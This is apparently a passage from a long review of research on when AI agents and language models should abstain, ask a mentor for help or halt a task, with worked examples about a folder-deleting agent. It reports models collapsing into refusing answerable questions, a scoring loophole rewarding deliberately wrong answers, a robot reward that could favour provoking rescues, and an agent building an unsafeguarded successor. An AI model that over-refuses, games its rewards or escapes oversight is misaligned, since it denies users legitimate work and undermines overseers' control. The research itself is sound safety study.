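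The agent learns nothing by abstaining because it doesn't see what would have happened if it had acted. It can't find out whether its caution outside the region was necessary, or notice that a danger has passed in a cube inside the region that it has given up on, much as Dayan and Huys's learner never corrected its errors about thoughts it had stopped. It also has to discover the bad cubes by suffering losses in them. If folders of photographs fell inside the region, an agent that manages folders would destroy several before it learned to leave them alone. Opening a folder or asking a mentor would provide the same information with less harm, but the model includes neither option.

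The radius also grows with the number of rounds, T, so an agent that expects to make more decisions accepts larger losses. This makes sense if later gains can make up for a loss, but the owner of the photographs would not accept losing them however many rounds followed. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any given loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. The algorithm also has to know L, T and the amount of noise, although a standard technique removes the need to know T.

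### Rewarding "I don't know"

Language models can decline to answer, so they offer a way to test learned abstention on a large scale. Ordinary training discourages abstention. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that such scoring is one reason models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They recommended penalizing errors.

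*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained models with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several responses to the same question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For example, one response might be wrong and another "I don't know". If both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from comparing them. With the ternary reward, the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the first response is correct instead, the average is 0.5 and abstaining becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourage it on questions it can.

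Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a set of factual questions with access to retrieved documents. The break-even chance is the threshold for each reward under Chow's reasoning.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
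| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with a reward of 0 cut the model's wrong answers by more than half and increased its correct ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. Abstention had a greater downside when all the questions were hard. On one set of multi-step questions without retrieved documents, correct answers from Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%.

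Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the largest surplus of correct over wrong answers. But a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize exactly that surplus, so the result doesn't show that 0 is suitable when the stakes are different. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 20 points, as it is for a wrong deletion, even the most cautious model in the table would lose 265 points per hundred questions, and refusing every question would be better.

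In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that the ternary reward fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. Their method estimates the model's chance of success, p, from its attempts at each question and adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstaining. If one of four attempts is correct, p is 0.25 and abstaining gets an extra 0.5. The adjustment encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, but it still changes sign at p = 0.5. The method beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 question sets, with one training run for each method, so the improvement could be due to chance.

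Some models abstained far too much. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite 2B answered 46.8% correctly and Qwen3 4B 67.5%.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
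| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often once the break-even chance exceeded its original accuracy. At a reward of 0.3 it answered no questions, although it had been getting nearly half of them right. Qwen's accuracy was above the break-even chance in every row, and it kept answering. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from two models and about 100 test questions.

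Jha and colleagues also saw the opposite failure. Before training, Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and the reward alone didn't teach it to abstain. It learned to abstain after a first stage of training on examples that included "I don't know".

### How training can end in refusing everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for the first kind of failure. In their model, a number v determines the probability p that the model answers a question:

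p = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

Training changes v at a rate of

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first terms in the brackets are the expected score for answering, from Chow's rule. The last term is an anchor, a penalty that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its starting version. v₀ is the starting value of v, and β sets the anchor's strength.

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies everything in the brackets. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand times. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal to start again. The same factor also weakens the anchor's pull back toward answering.

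By itself, this would only make learning slow. If each question had its own v, training would gradually raise v for questions worth answering and lower it for the rest, and with a weak anchor the model would end up following Chow's rule. In Che and colleagues' analysis, a collapse requires three conditions together:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The questions share a limited internal measure of confidence, so that lowering v for hard questions also lowers it for easy ones.
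- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose 80% of the questions are hard, with a 25% chance of success, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. At λ = 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.818. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. A model that answers everything therefore averages −2.355, one that refuses everything gets 0, and one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.145. Refusing everything achieves 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything. As a model collapses into refusing everything, its average reward climbs toward zero, which would look like progress to a developer watching it.

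Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short trivia questions in roughly these proportions. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read p directly. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions not used in training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

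Che and colleagues traced the collapse to the reward signal from the hard questions. In a control experiment that removed that signal and left everything else the same, the median for the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward signal on a fixed set of test questions was exactly zero, and the pull of the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control, the reward signal was 108.

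The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median fell just as fast and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0. The recovery was partial, since the average over the same questions was only 0.65. The smaller model hadn't recovered after 8,000 steps.

The training method can also change the penalty's effect. Many developers divide each response's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose a model abstains in seven of eight responses and answers wrongly in the other, with a penalty of 20. The average reward is −2.5 and the standard deviation is about 6.6, so the wrong answer gets a signal of about −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the signal is also −2.65, and a lone correct answer gets +2.65. Once answers are rare, the size of the penalty no longer matters and the threshold for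 answering moves to 0.5. A folder agent trained this way could learn to delete folders with a 60% chance of being duplicates, although its designer had set a penalty that requires 95%. Che and colleagues confirmed this effect by exact calculation and by training a small decision layer on top of a fixed model. Their experiments on whole models used a method without this division, so the division can't have caused those collapses.

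### Why other models kept answering

Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used similar rewards without a collapse, but Che and colleagues give three reasons why these results don't contradict their theory. Both earlier groups used a penalty of 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changed nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering every question gained points on average. And if answering every question lost points on average, a rising reward over a short training run still wouldn't be evidence against a collapse.

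The second reason fits some of the figures. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents was right on about 53% of the questions it attempted, slightly above the threshold of 0.5. The reason fits Qwen2.5 7B without documents less well. Before training, that model was right on only 39% of its attempts on the same set of factual questions, yet after training it still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. The comparison is loose because the theory concerns the training questions and these figures come from test questions. Still, it suggests that losing points on average doesn't always lead to a collapse. That is consistent with the theory, which also requires the other two conditions. Jha and colleagues' Granite model behaved more as the theory predicts.

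Che and colleagues chose their questions so that answering everything would lose points. They tested one family of small models, which could refuse only by using a single symbol, whereas the models in the other studies could refuse in their own words. A developer can still guard against a collapse by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, instead of relying on the average reward.

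### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the chance of success is q, training pushes c at a rate of 2(q − c), which is zero only when the reported confidence equals the true chance. A model that reports 0 for a question it gets right 95% of the time gets a strong push of 1.9 upward, whereas a model that almost always refuses such a question gets almost none.

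The term α × Y rewards correct answers, and α must be greater than 1. Without this term, a model with well-calibrated confidence would score 0.79 on average for questions it gets right 30% of the time. It could instead score 1 by giving deliberately wrong answers and reporting a confidence of 0.

The system applies the threshold only after training, withholding any answer whose reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). A designer can therefore change the penalty λ without retraining the model. For the folder agent, the threshold would be 0.952 at a penalty of 20 and 0.990 at a penalty of 100. Including the threshold in the training score brings back part of the problem. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every report below a threshold of 0.750 the same score, and the learned confidence drifted to 0.7499 and stayed there.

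With α at 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of easy questions rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues obtained the model's confidence from a small added layer that reads its internal state. They haven't tested whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words just as well.

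This remedy is harder to apply to actions. A wrong answer to a trivia question during training does no harm, but a folder agent that had to delete every folder to learn how confident to be would destroy the files it was supposed to protect. Its designers could have it predict whether each folder is a duplicate and check the prediction by comparing the files, or they could let it practice on copies. Either way, the agent would find out whether deleting the folder would have been right, which it doesn't when it abstains. But its confidence would be reliable only for folders like those in training.

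## Deferral: learning when to ask for help

An agent that abstains from deleting a folder gains nothing and learns nothing. Asking the owner can be better than either deleting or abstaining. If the owner always knows whether the folder is a duplicate, the agent can delete it after a yes and leave it alone after a no. With a 97% chance of a duplicate and a price of 0.1 for the owner's attention, asking is worth

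0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.87

compared with 0.37 for deleting at once and 0 for leaving the folder alone.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance of a duplicate and c the price of asking. Asking is worth p − c and deleting is worth p − 20(1 − p), so asking is the better of the two when

c < 20(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the expected loss that asking prevents. At p = 0.97 it is 0.6, so asking would still beat deleting if the loss from taking up the owner's attention were 0.5 instead of 0.1. At 0.1, asking beats both alternatives whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.995, which includes the agent's whole plausible range of 0.85 to 0.99. Chow's rule and pessimism gave different answers for this folder, but they give the same answer once the agent can ask.

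Unlike abstaining, asking also gives the agent evidence. The pessimistic agent needed about 375 cases before it would delete a folder without help. Asking about 375 folders incurs a total penalty of 37.5, slightly less than the penalty for two wrong deletions.

Mentors make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking and then obeying is worth 0.87 − 1.57e, which is better than deleting at once as long as the owner is wrong less than about 32% of the time. If the true chance of a duplicate is 0.85, asking is worth 0.75 − 3.85e, and leaving the folder alone is better if the owner is wrong more than about 19% of the time. Asking an owner who approves every request without looking is worse than having no owner to ask, because the agent loses 0.1 by asking and then deletes anyway. This is worth 0.27 at p = 0.97 and −2.25 at p = 0.85.

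These calculations assume that the agent already knows roughly what can go wrong. Theorists have studied a harder problem, where the agent starts out knowing very little and some mistakes are permanent.

### Why an agent can't try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and studied asymptotically optimal agents. In any world that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached. They proved that it also ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent can no longer do anything that would destroy it, which would be a severe restriction in the real world.

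The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it has tried some risky sequence of actions 99 times and never tries it again. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the hundredth attempt brings the highest reward forever. The agent can't tell this world from the real one, and its guarantee covers both, so it has to make the hundredth attempt. The same argument then applies to the next one. If each attempt has a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most

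(1 − ε)^k

which shrinks to zero. At ε = 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand.

The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds without this assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent that researchers had designed by then. The guarantee of asymptotic optimality is also less valuable than it sounds, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

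An agent without this guarantee can stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is an even chance that this time never comes. With γ = 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action. It may miss a lasting improvement, just as a pessimistic agent may leave every folder alone.

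The alternative is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee. It usually follows its own best estimates, but hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, its chance of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The experiments ran Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7% of its steps. It earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe if its mentor is, but it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

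### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also tried to make the agent's own choices safer. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, then follows the plan whose worst outcome across those models is best.

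To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly picks one model of the world and one of its mentor, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the worst case of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the agent hands control to the mentor. It also defers if every plan has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often.

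The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. One possible model of the world matches reality until the agent first deletes a folder of photographs, after which reward is zero forever. The agent has never deleted one, so no past observation counts against this model. If β is high enough, the model is always among those the agent considers. The worst-case reward for deleting the photographs is then zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. The same argument works for other unprecedented events, so the designers never had to tell the agent that photographs matter.

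Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause a given event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world, and c is how probable the imagined model is relative to the true one. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β has to be at least 0.9999995 to keep this chance below 5%. A long period under the mentor's control beforehand would raise w, so the agent could be less pessimistic.

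The guarantee covers only events that a program could recognize from the agent's record of observations and actions, within limits on computing time and memory. For example, if a directory listing marks links, deleting through one can count as unprecedented even if the agent would otherwise have overlooked the mark. The guarantee doesn't help if nothing in the record distinguishes links from folders, because the deletion then looks like many the agent has made before.

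A pessimistic agent can learn to do better than its mentor. In another example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter also point out a risk in relying on a mentor who watches and steps in. Such a mentor has to recognize danger when it appears, whereas a mentor who acts in the agent's place just has to avoid it, and may do so only because the dangerous sequence of actions is complicated and unfamiliar.

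They offer no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models. Their performance results cover only the long run, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many questions to expect in the first year.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A simpler rule is to ask for help when the situation is unlike anything the mentor has already dealt with. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces T situations, each described by n numbers. The agent's action in each situation has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is its overall chance of survival. The agent never sees the chances and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do.

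They first proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from other sections. The wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that guesses will be wrong in about half the sections, so over a million rounds it takes about 500,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. Asking for help in a small fraction of the sections hardly improves that chance.

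Plaut and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The second, much as in the model of Liaw and Plaut, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

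Their agent occasionally asks the mentor for help at random times, and learns from the answers to predict the mentor's action. It also compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it asked and the mentor took the action it is now considering. If none is close enough, it asks again. As T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking falls to zero.

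An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward in environments where they cannot come back from some states. They measure regret by comparing the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state. An agent that immediately falls into a trap therefore has very high regret, although it would count as a success under asymptotic optimality.

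Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument runs as follows for n = 1, L = 1 and a million rounds:

1. The agent asks at random about 32,000 times. This limits the number of times it mispredicts the mentor to about 32.
2. It also asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.001 away, so each misprediction in a familiar situation adds at most 0.001 to the risk.
3. The total added risk is about 32 × 0.001, or 0.03.
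4. One bad step can spoil every later round, so the agent may lose up to 0.03 of a million rewards, or about 32,000.

In general, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is slower than linear growth in T, but only slightly slower when a situation takes many numbers to describe.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Growth of the number of questions | Share of a million rounds |
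|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% |
| 3 | T^(7/8) | 18% |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 93% |

The questions have to cover the whole range of situations, which grows very quickly with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions, but they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is again a problem when links look like folders. Plaut and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that a good description would place such cases far apart, and that the agent only needs to detect what is unfamiliar. But an agent that could tell links from folders would probably not have made the mistake.

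### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the pessimistic agent. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and, by its beliefs, risks this large penalty.

Its value V is a weighted average of future rewards, so it stays on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L in every step from now on and expects a reward of 1 otherwise. Then

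V = 1 − q(L + 1)

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan is −1 or lower, which here means q is at least 2/(L + 1). It therefore keeps control only if q is below 2% when L = 99, or below 0.1% when L = 1,999.

Because V is the value of the best plan, the agent doesn't ask about every action that looks dangerous. If deleting a folder seems risky and leaving it alone seems safe, it leaves the folder alone. It asks when no action looks safe enough. An ordinary pessimistic agent would delete a folder if deleting it were worth −2.15 and leaving it might be worth −5. If it could also hand the decision to the owner at a value of −1, the same agent would call the owner.

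The agent also hands over at random so that it can learn from its mentors. At step t it starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under a mentor shrinks to zero, but slowly. At γ = 0.99, these formulas put a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth. At γ = 0.9, the share around the millionth step is about 19%. By comparison, handovers for safety are limited in number over the agent's whole life. Their expected number is at most

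L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is again the initial probability of the true model. With L = 99, γ = 0.99 and w at one in a million, this comes to about 137,000 steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor. They describe its regret as growing on the order of T^(2/3+ε), where ε can be any small positive number. More exactly, this limits how many of the first T steps leave the agent's value at least ε below the best mentor's. The underlying bound also contains a term of 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). At L = 99, this term alone is larger than T until about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, so the bound gives no information before then. The agent may do much better in practice, but nobody has tested it.

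The safety guarantee again concerns unprecedented events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize an event from the agent's history and latest action. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for some fixed constant C, the agent's own policy never triggers the event until a mentor has done so. The reasoning resembles that of Cohen and Hutter. A short program can describe a world in which the event's first occurrence starts an endless run of −L, so the agent's beliefs give that world too much weight to ignore.

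Simple events are therefore the easiest to guard against. Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L that the guarantee requires, so ten more bits require an L about a thousand times larger. That makes the term in the performance bound about a million times larger.

The protection weakens gradually as precedents accumulate. If L is a thousand times the minimum for some event, the guarantee still prevents the agent from causing that event until it has happened 36 times. If an owner occasionally deleted old photographs, the agent would not immediately be free to do the same.

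Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits of their agent. No computer can run it exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable world. The guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent has created. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't surpass its mentors in ways that require something unprecedented. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Compared with Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one is simpler, can have several mentors and comes with rates of convergence, but engineers couldn't use either agent in practice.

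### Handing over and breaking off

Golden Handcuffs interrupts an agent when a learned value falls too low, as does Dayan and Huys's model of serotonin. Ebtekar and Cohen started from a mathematical theory of ideal agents, not the brain, so the resemblance isn't evidence that serotonin works this way. But comparing the two helps show which parts of the serotonin model caused its learner's mistakes.

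| | Dayan and Huys's learner | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| When it stops | More often the further the value falls below 0 | Always, at a value of −1 or lower |
| Where the low value comes from | Bad outcomes it has experienced | A penalty that its beliefs allow but it has never received |
| What happens next | A new train of thought starts at random | A mentor chooses the next action |
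| What it learns from the interruption | Nothing | What follows from the mentor's action |

The Golden Handcuffs agent can stop before any harm occurs, which neither Dayan and Huys's learner nor the folder agent with a flexible fear weight could do.

The last row of the table matters most for learning. When a mentor takes over, the agent sees a competent action and its result in the situation that made the agent stop. If the result is good, the agent raises its value estimate for similar situations. But it learns nothing about actions that its mentors also avoid. If deleting some kind of folder is harmless but no mentor ever deletes one, the agent will keep treating the deletion as a possible disaster.

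The two would also respond differently to losing their inhibition. If somebody removed the handover from the Golden Handcuffs agent, its values would still include the imagined penalty, so it would still prefer familiar actions. But it would lose the mentor's help when none of its own options looked safe.

### Robots that ask for help

Engineers have built working systems on much simpler rules. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model plans a robot's actions, and a method called KnowNo determines when the robot should ask a person. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cutoff from past cases with known answers. The options that pass the cutoff include the right one at a chosen rate, as long as new cases resemble the past ones. The robot acts if only one option passes and asks if more than one does.

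Suppose the folder agent gives a score of 0.6 to deleting the folder, 0.3 to moving it to the trash and 0.1 to leaving it. With a cutoff of 0.2, two options remain and the agent asks, but with a cutoff of 0.4, only deleting remains and it deletes the folder. The rule depends on how many options are plausible, not on how much harm a mistake would do or whether the person would know the answer.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to account for how useful a person's help would be when deciding whether to ask for it. The robot explores tunnels and similar terrain while a remote operator supervises it and can guide it by placing a waypoint. Using Conservative Q-Learning on 134 logged simulator runs, the robot learned to choose at each moment between carrying on and sending an alert. The same network also learned to predict how much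 progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in.

Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with three others in simulation, using operators modeled on real novices and experts. The threshold rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The score rule sent an alert when predicted progress was low and predicted helpfulness was high enough. LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, learned from the same data but did not plan ahead.

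| Policy | Area explored, expert | Area explored, novice | Area per alert, expert | Area per alert, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 199.0 m² | 189.7 m² | 8.3 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Score rule | 218.6 m² | 205.4 m² | 14.6 m² | 10.8 m² |
| LinUCB | 224.3 m² | 205.8 m² | 16.8 m² | 13.2 m² |
| Learned policy without the two predictions | 220.2 m² | 198.6 m² | 17.4 m² | 14.8 m² |
| Full learned policy | 232.0 m² | 217.0 m² | 21.1 m² | 16.7 m² |

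Without the two predictions, the learned policy explored less area than LinUCB, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement. With novice operators, adding only the prediction of the robot's own progress raised the explored area to 215.9 square meters, nearly as much as with the full policy.

Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without human intervention to check whether it helped. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more on average when a person intervened.

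They then ran a trial with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order while also checking objects that the robot had detected.

| Measure | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
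| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy covered 14% more ground than the threshold rule with about a third fewer alerts, and operators found the work less demanding. Their trust in the robot and their ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ clearly between the two policies. The trial was small, tested one kind of task, and didn't include the two stronger baselines from the simulation. But its operators had other work to do and could ignore the robot, which the theories don't account for. The downside of asking a question would be even greater if several robots needed the same operator.

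In training, the robot gets a reward of 1 for a step in which it makes progress alone, but between 6 and 11 for an alert that leads to a helpful intervention. The robot sent fewer alerts in the trial, which suggests that this difference did not make it ask too often there. A designer who copied this reward could still end up with an agent that gets into difficulty in order to be rescued.

Jiang and colleagues measured exploration, not whether asking for help prevents irreversible damage. Their robot mostly asks when it expects to make little progress alone. This rule can miss destructive actions that count as good progress, such as moving quickly toward a ledge or deleting 48,000 files in 103 seconds. In these cases, the decision to ask has to depend on what the next action could destroy. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind, in which an agent asks for help in states that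 it may be unable to reverse.

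## Stopping partway through a task

An agent can have a good reason to stop and still stop too late. It can prevent harm by stopping before an irreversible action, but can only report the harm if it stops afterward. Stopping partway through a task can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting. Timing made no difference in Dayan and Huys's simulation, where a train of thought could end at any point without a penalty.

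### Halting as an optimal stopping problem

An optimal stopping problem is a series of choices between stopping, for whatever the current position is worth, and continuing. The best rule is

value now = max(value of halting here, expected value after the next step)

and the way to apply it is to work backward from the last step. Chow's rule covers the simplest case, with one step left and a halting value of 0.

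Suppose the folder agent clears space in two steps, first moving a folder out of its usual place and then deleting it. If the chance that the folder has a duplicate is p, deleting it is worth 21p − 20. Halting before the move is worth 0, because nothing has changed. If the agent halts after the move, the disk is still full and a program that needs the folder may not find it. Suppose this outcome is worth −2 if nobody knows where the folder went, −0.5 if the agent tells the owner, and −0.2 if the agent puts the folder back.

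| Where the agent halts | Value of halting | Deleting is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0 | 0.952 |
| After the move, folder put back | −0.2 | 0.943 |
| After the move, owner told | −0.5 | 0.929 |
| After the move, nobody told | −2 | 0.857 |

The agent begins with its usual estimate of 0.97 and moves the folder. Then it notices a recent date on one of the files, and its estimate drops to 0.9. Deleting is now worth −1.1, so the agent would have done better not to start. But if it can only freeze and say nothing, halting is worth −2, so deleting is the better choice, even with a one in ten chance of destroying files that exist nowhere else. Putting the folder back is worth −0.2, which is better than either.

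The worse the state an agent would leave behind by halting, the more doubt it should tolerate before it halts. A designer who wants an agent to stop when unsure therefore has to ensure that it can stop in a good state, for example by making each step easy to undo.

The order of the steps also affects the task's value. Suppose the agent can check whether the folder is a duplicate without losing any reward. If it checks before moving anything, the task is worth 0.97. If it checks between the two steps, the task is worth 0.964 when it puts the other folders back and 0.91 when it abandons them. If it checks after the deletion, the task is worth 0.37, the same as without a check.

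Sometimes the irreversible step comes first, as when an agent cancels a flight before looking for a replacement. With the same odds and stakes as in the folder example, canceling first is worth 0.37 and looking first is worth 0.97.

To follow the stopping rule, an agent needs a good estimate of its chances of success early enough to act on it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a confidence score for the final answer comes too late, and that the useful question at each step is whether intervening now would change the outcome.

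Confidence in the individual steps doesn't settle this either. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, about 60% of runs contain no error when errors are independent, but 99% contain none when all the errors fall in the same few runs. The confidence in each step is equally accurate in both cases. In runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence that appeared only at late steps, so averaging over all steps concealed it. Overconfidence at late steps is a problem because the action that changes something often comes at the end.

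### A test with paired tasks

AgentAbstain, the test by Liu and colleagues, contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes, which are simulated workplaces with their own data and tools. Some tools only look up or verify information. Others, called commit tools, change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In about half the pairs, the agent is told to change something, and in the rest, to produce a report or an analysis. Language models wrote the sandboxes and tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them as well designed.

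Each pair consists of two versions of a task, the second with one detail changed so that acting is wrong. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent acts on the first version and abstains on the second. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, because each gets one version of every pair wrong. An agent that acts at random with probability a, whatever the task, gets a pair right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

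The detail that should stop the agent is one of eight kinds. The last column shows the average score of the 17 models tested.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| Conflicting requirements | A flight out of Paris on the day the user is traveling there | 33% |
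| High stakes | Posting the user's salary to a company channel | 36% |
| No suitable tool | A Slack message, with only email tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool that always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 p.m. and the calendar says 3 p.m. | 28% |
| Risk discovered during the task | Files in a temporary folder marked "do not delete" | 55% |

An agent could recognize the first five before using any tool, so 166 of the pairs test whether it refrains from starting, and the other 97 test whether it stops partway. Agents did not do consistently worse on the 97. They were better at detecting that they lacked a working tool than at detecting incomplete or contradictory information. The last row is close to the folder agent's situation, and the average model handled only about half of the pairs in that row correctly.

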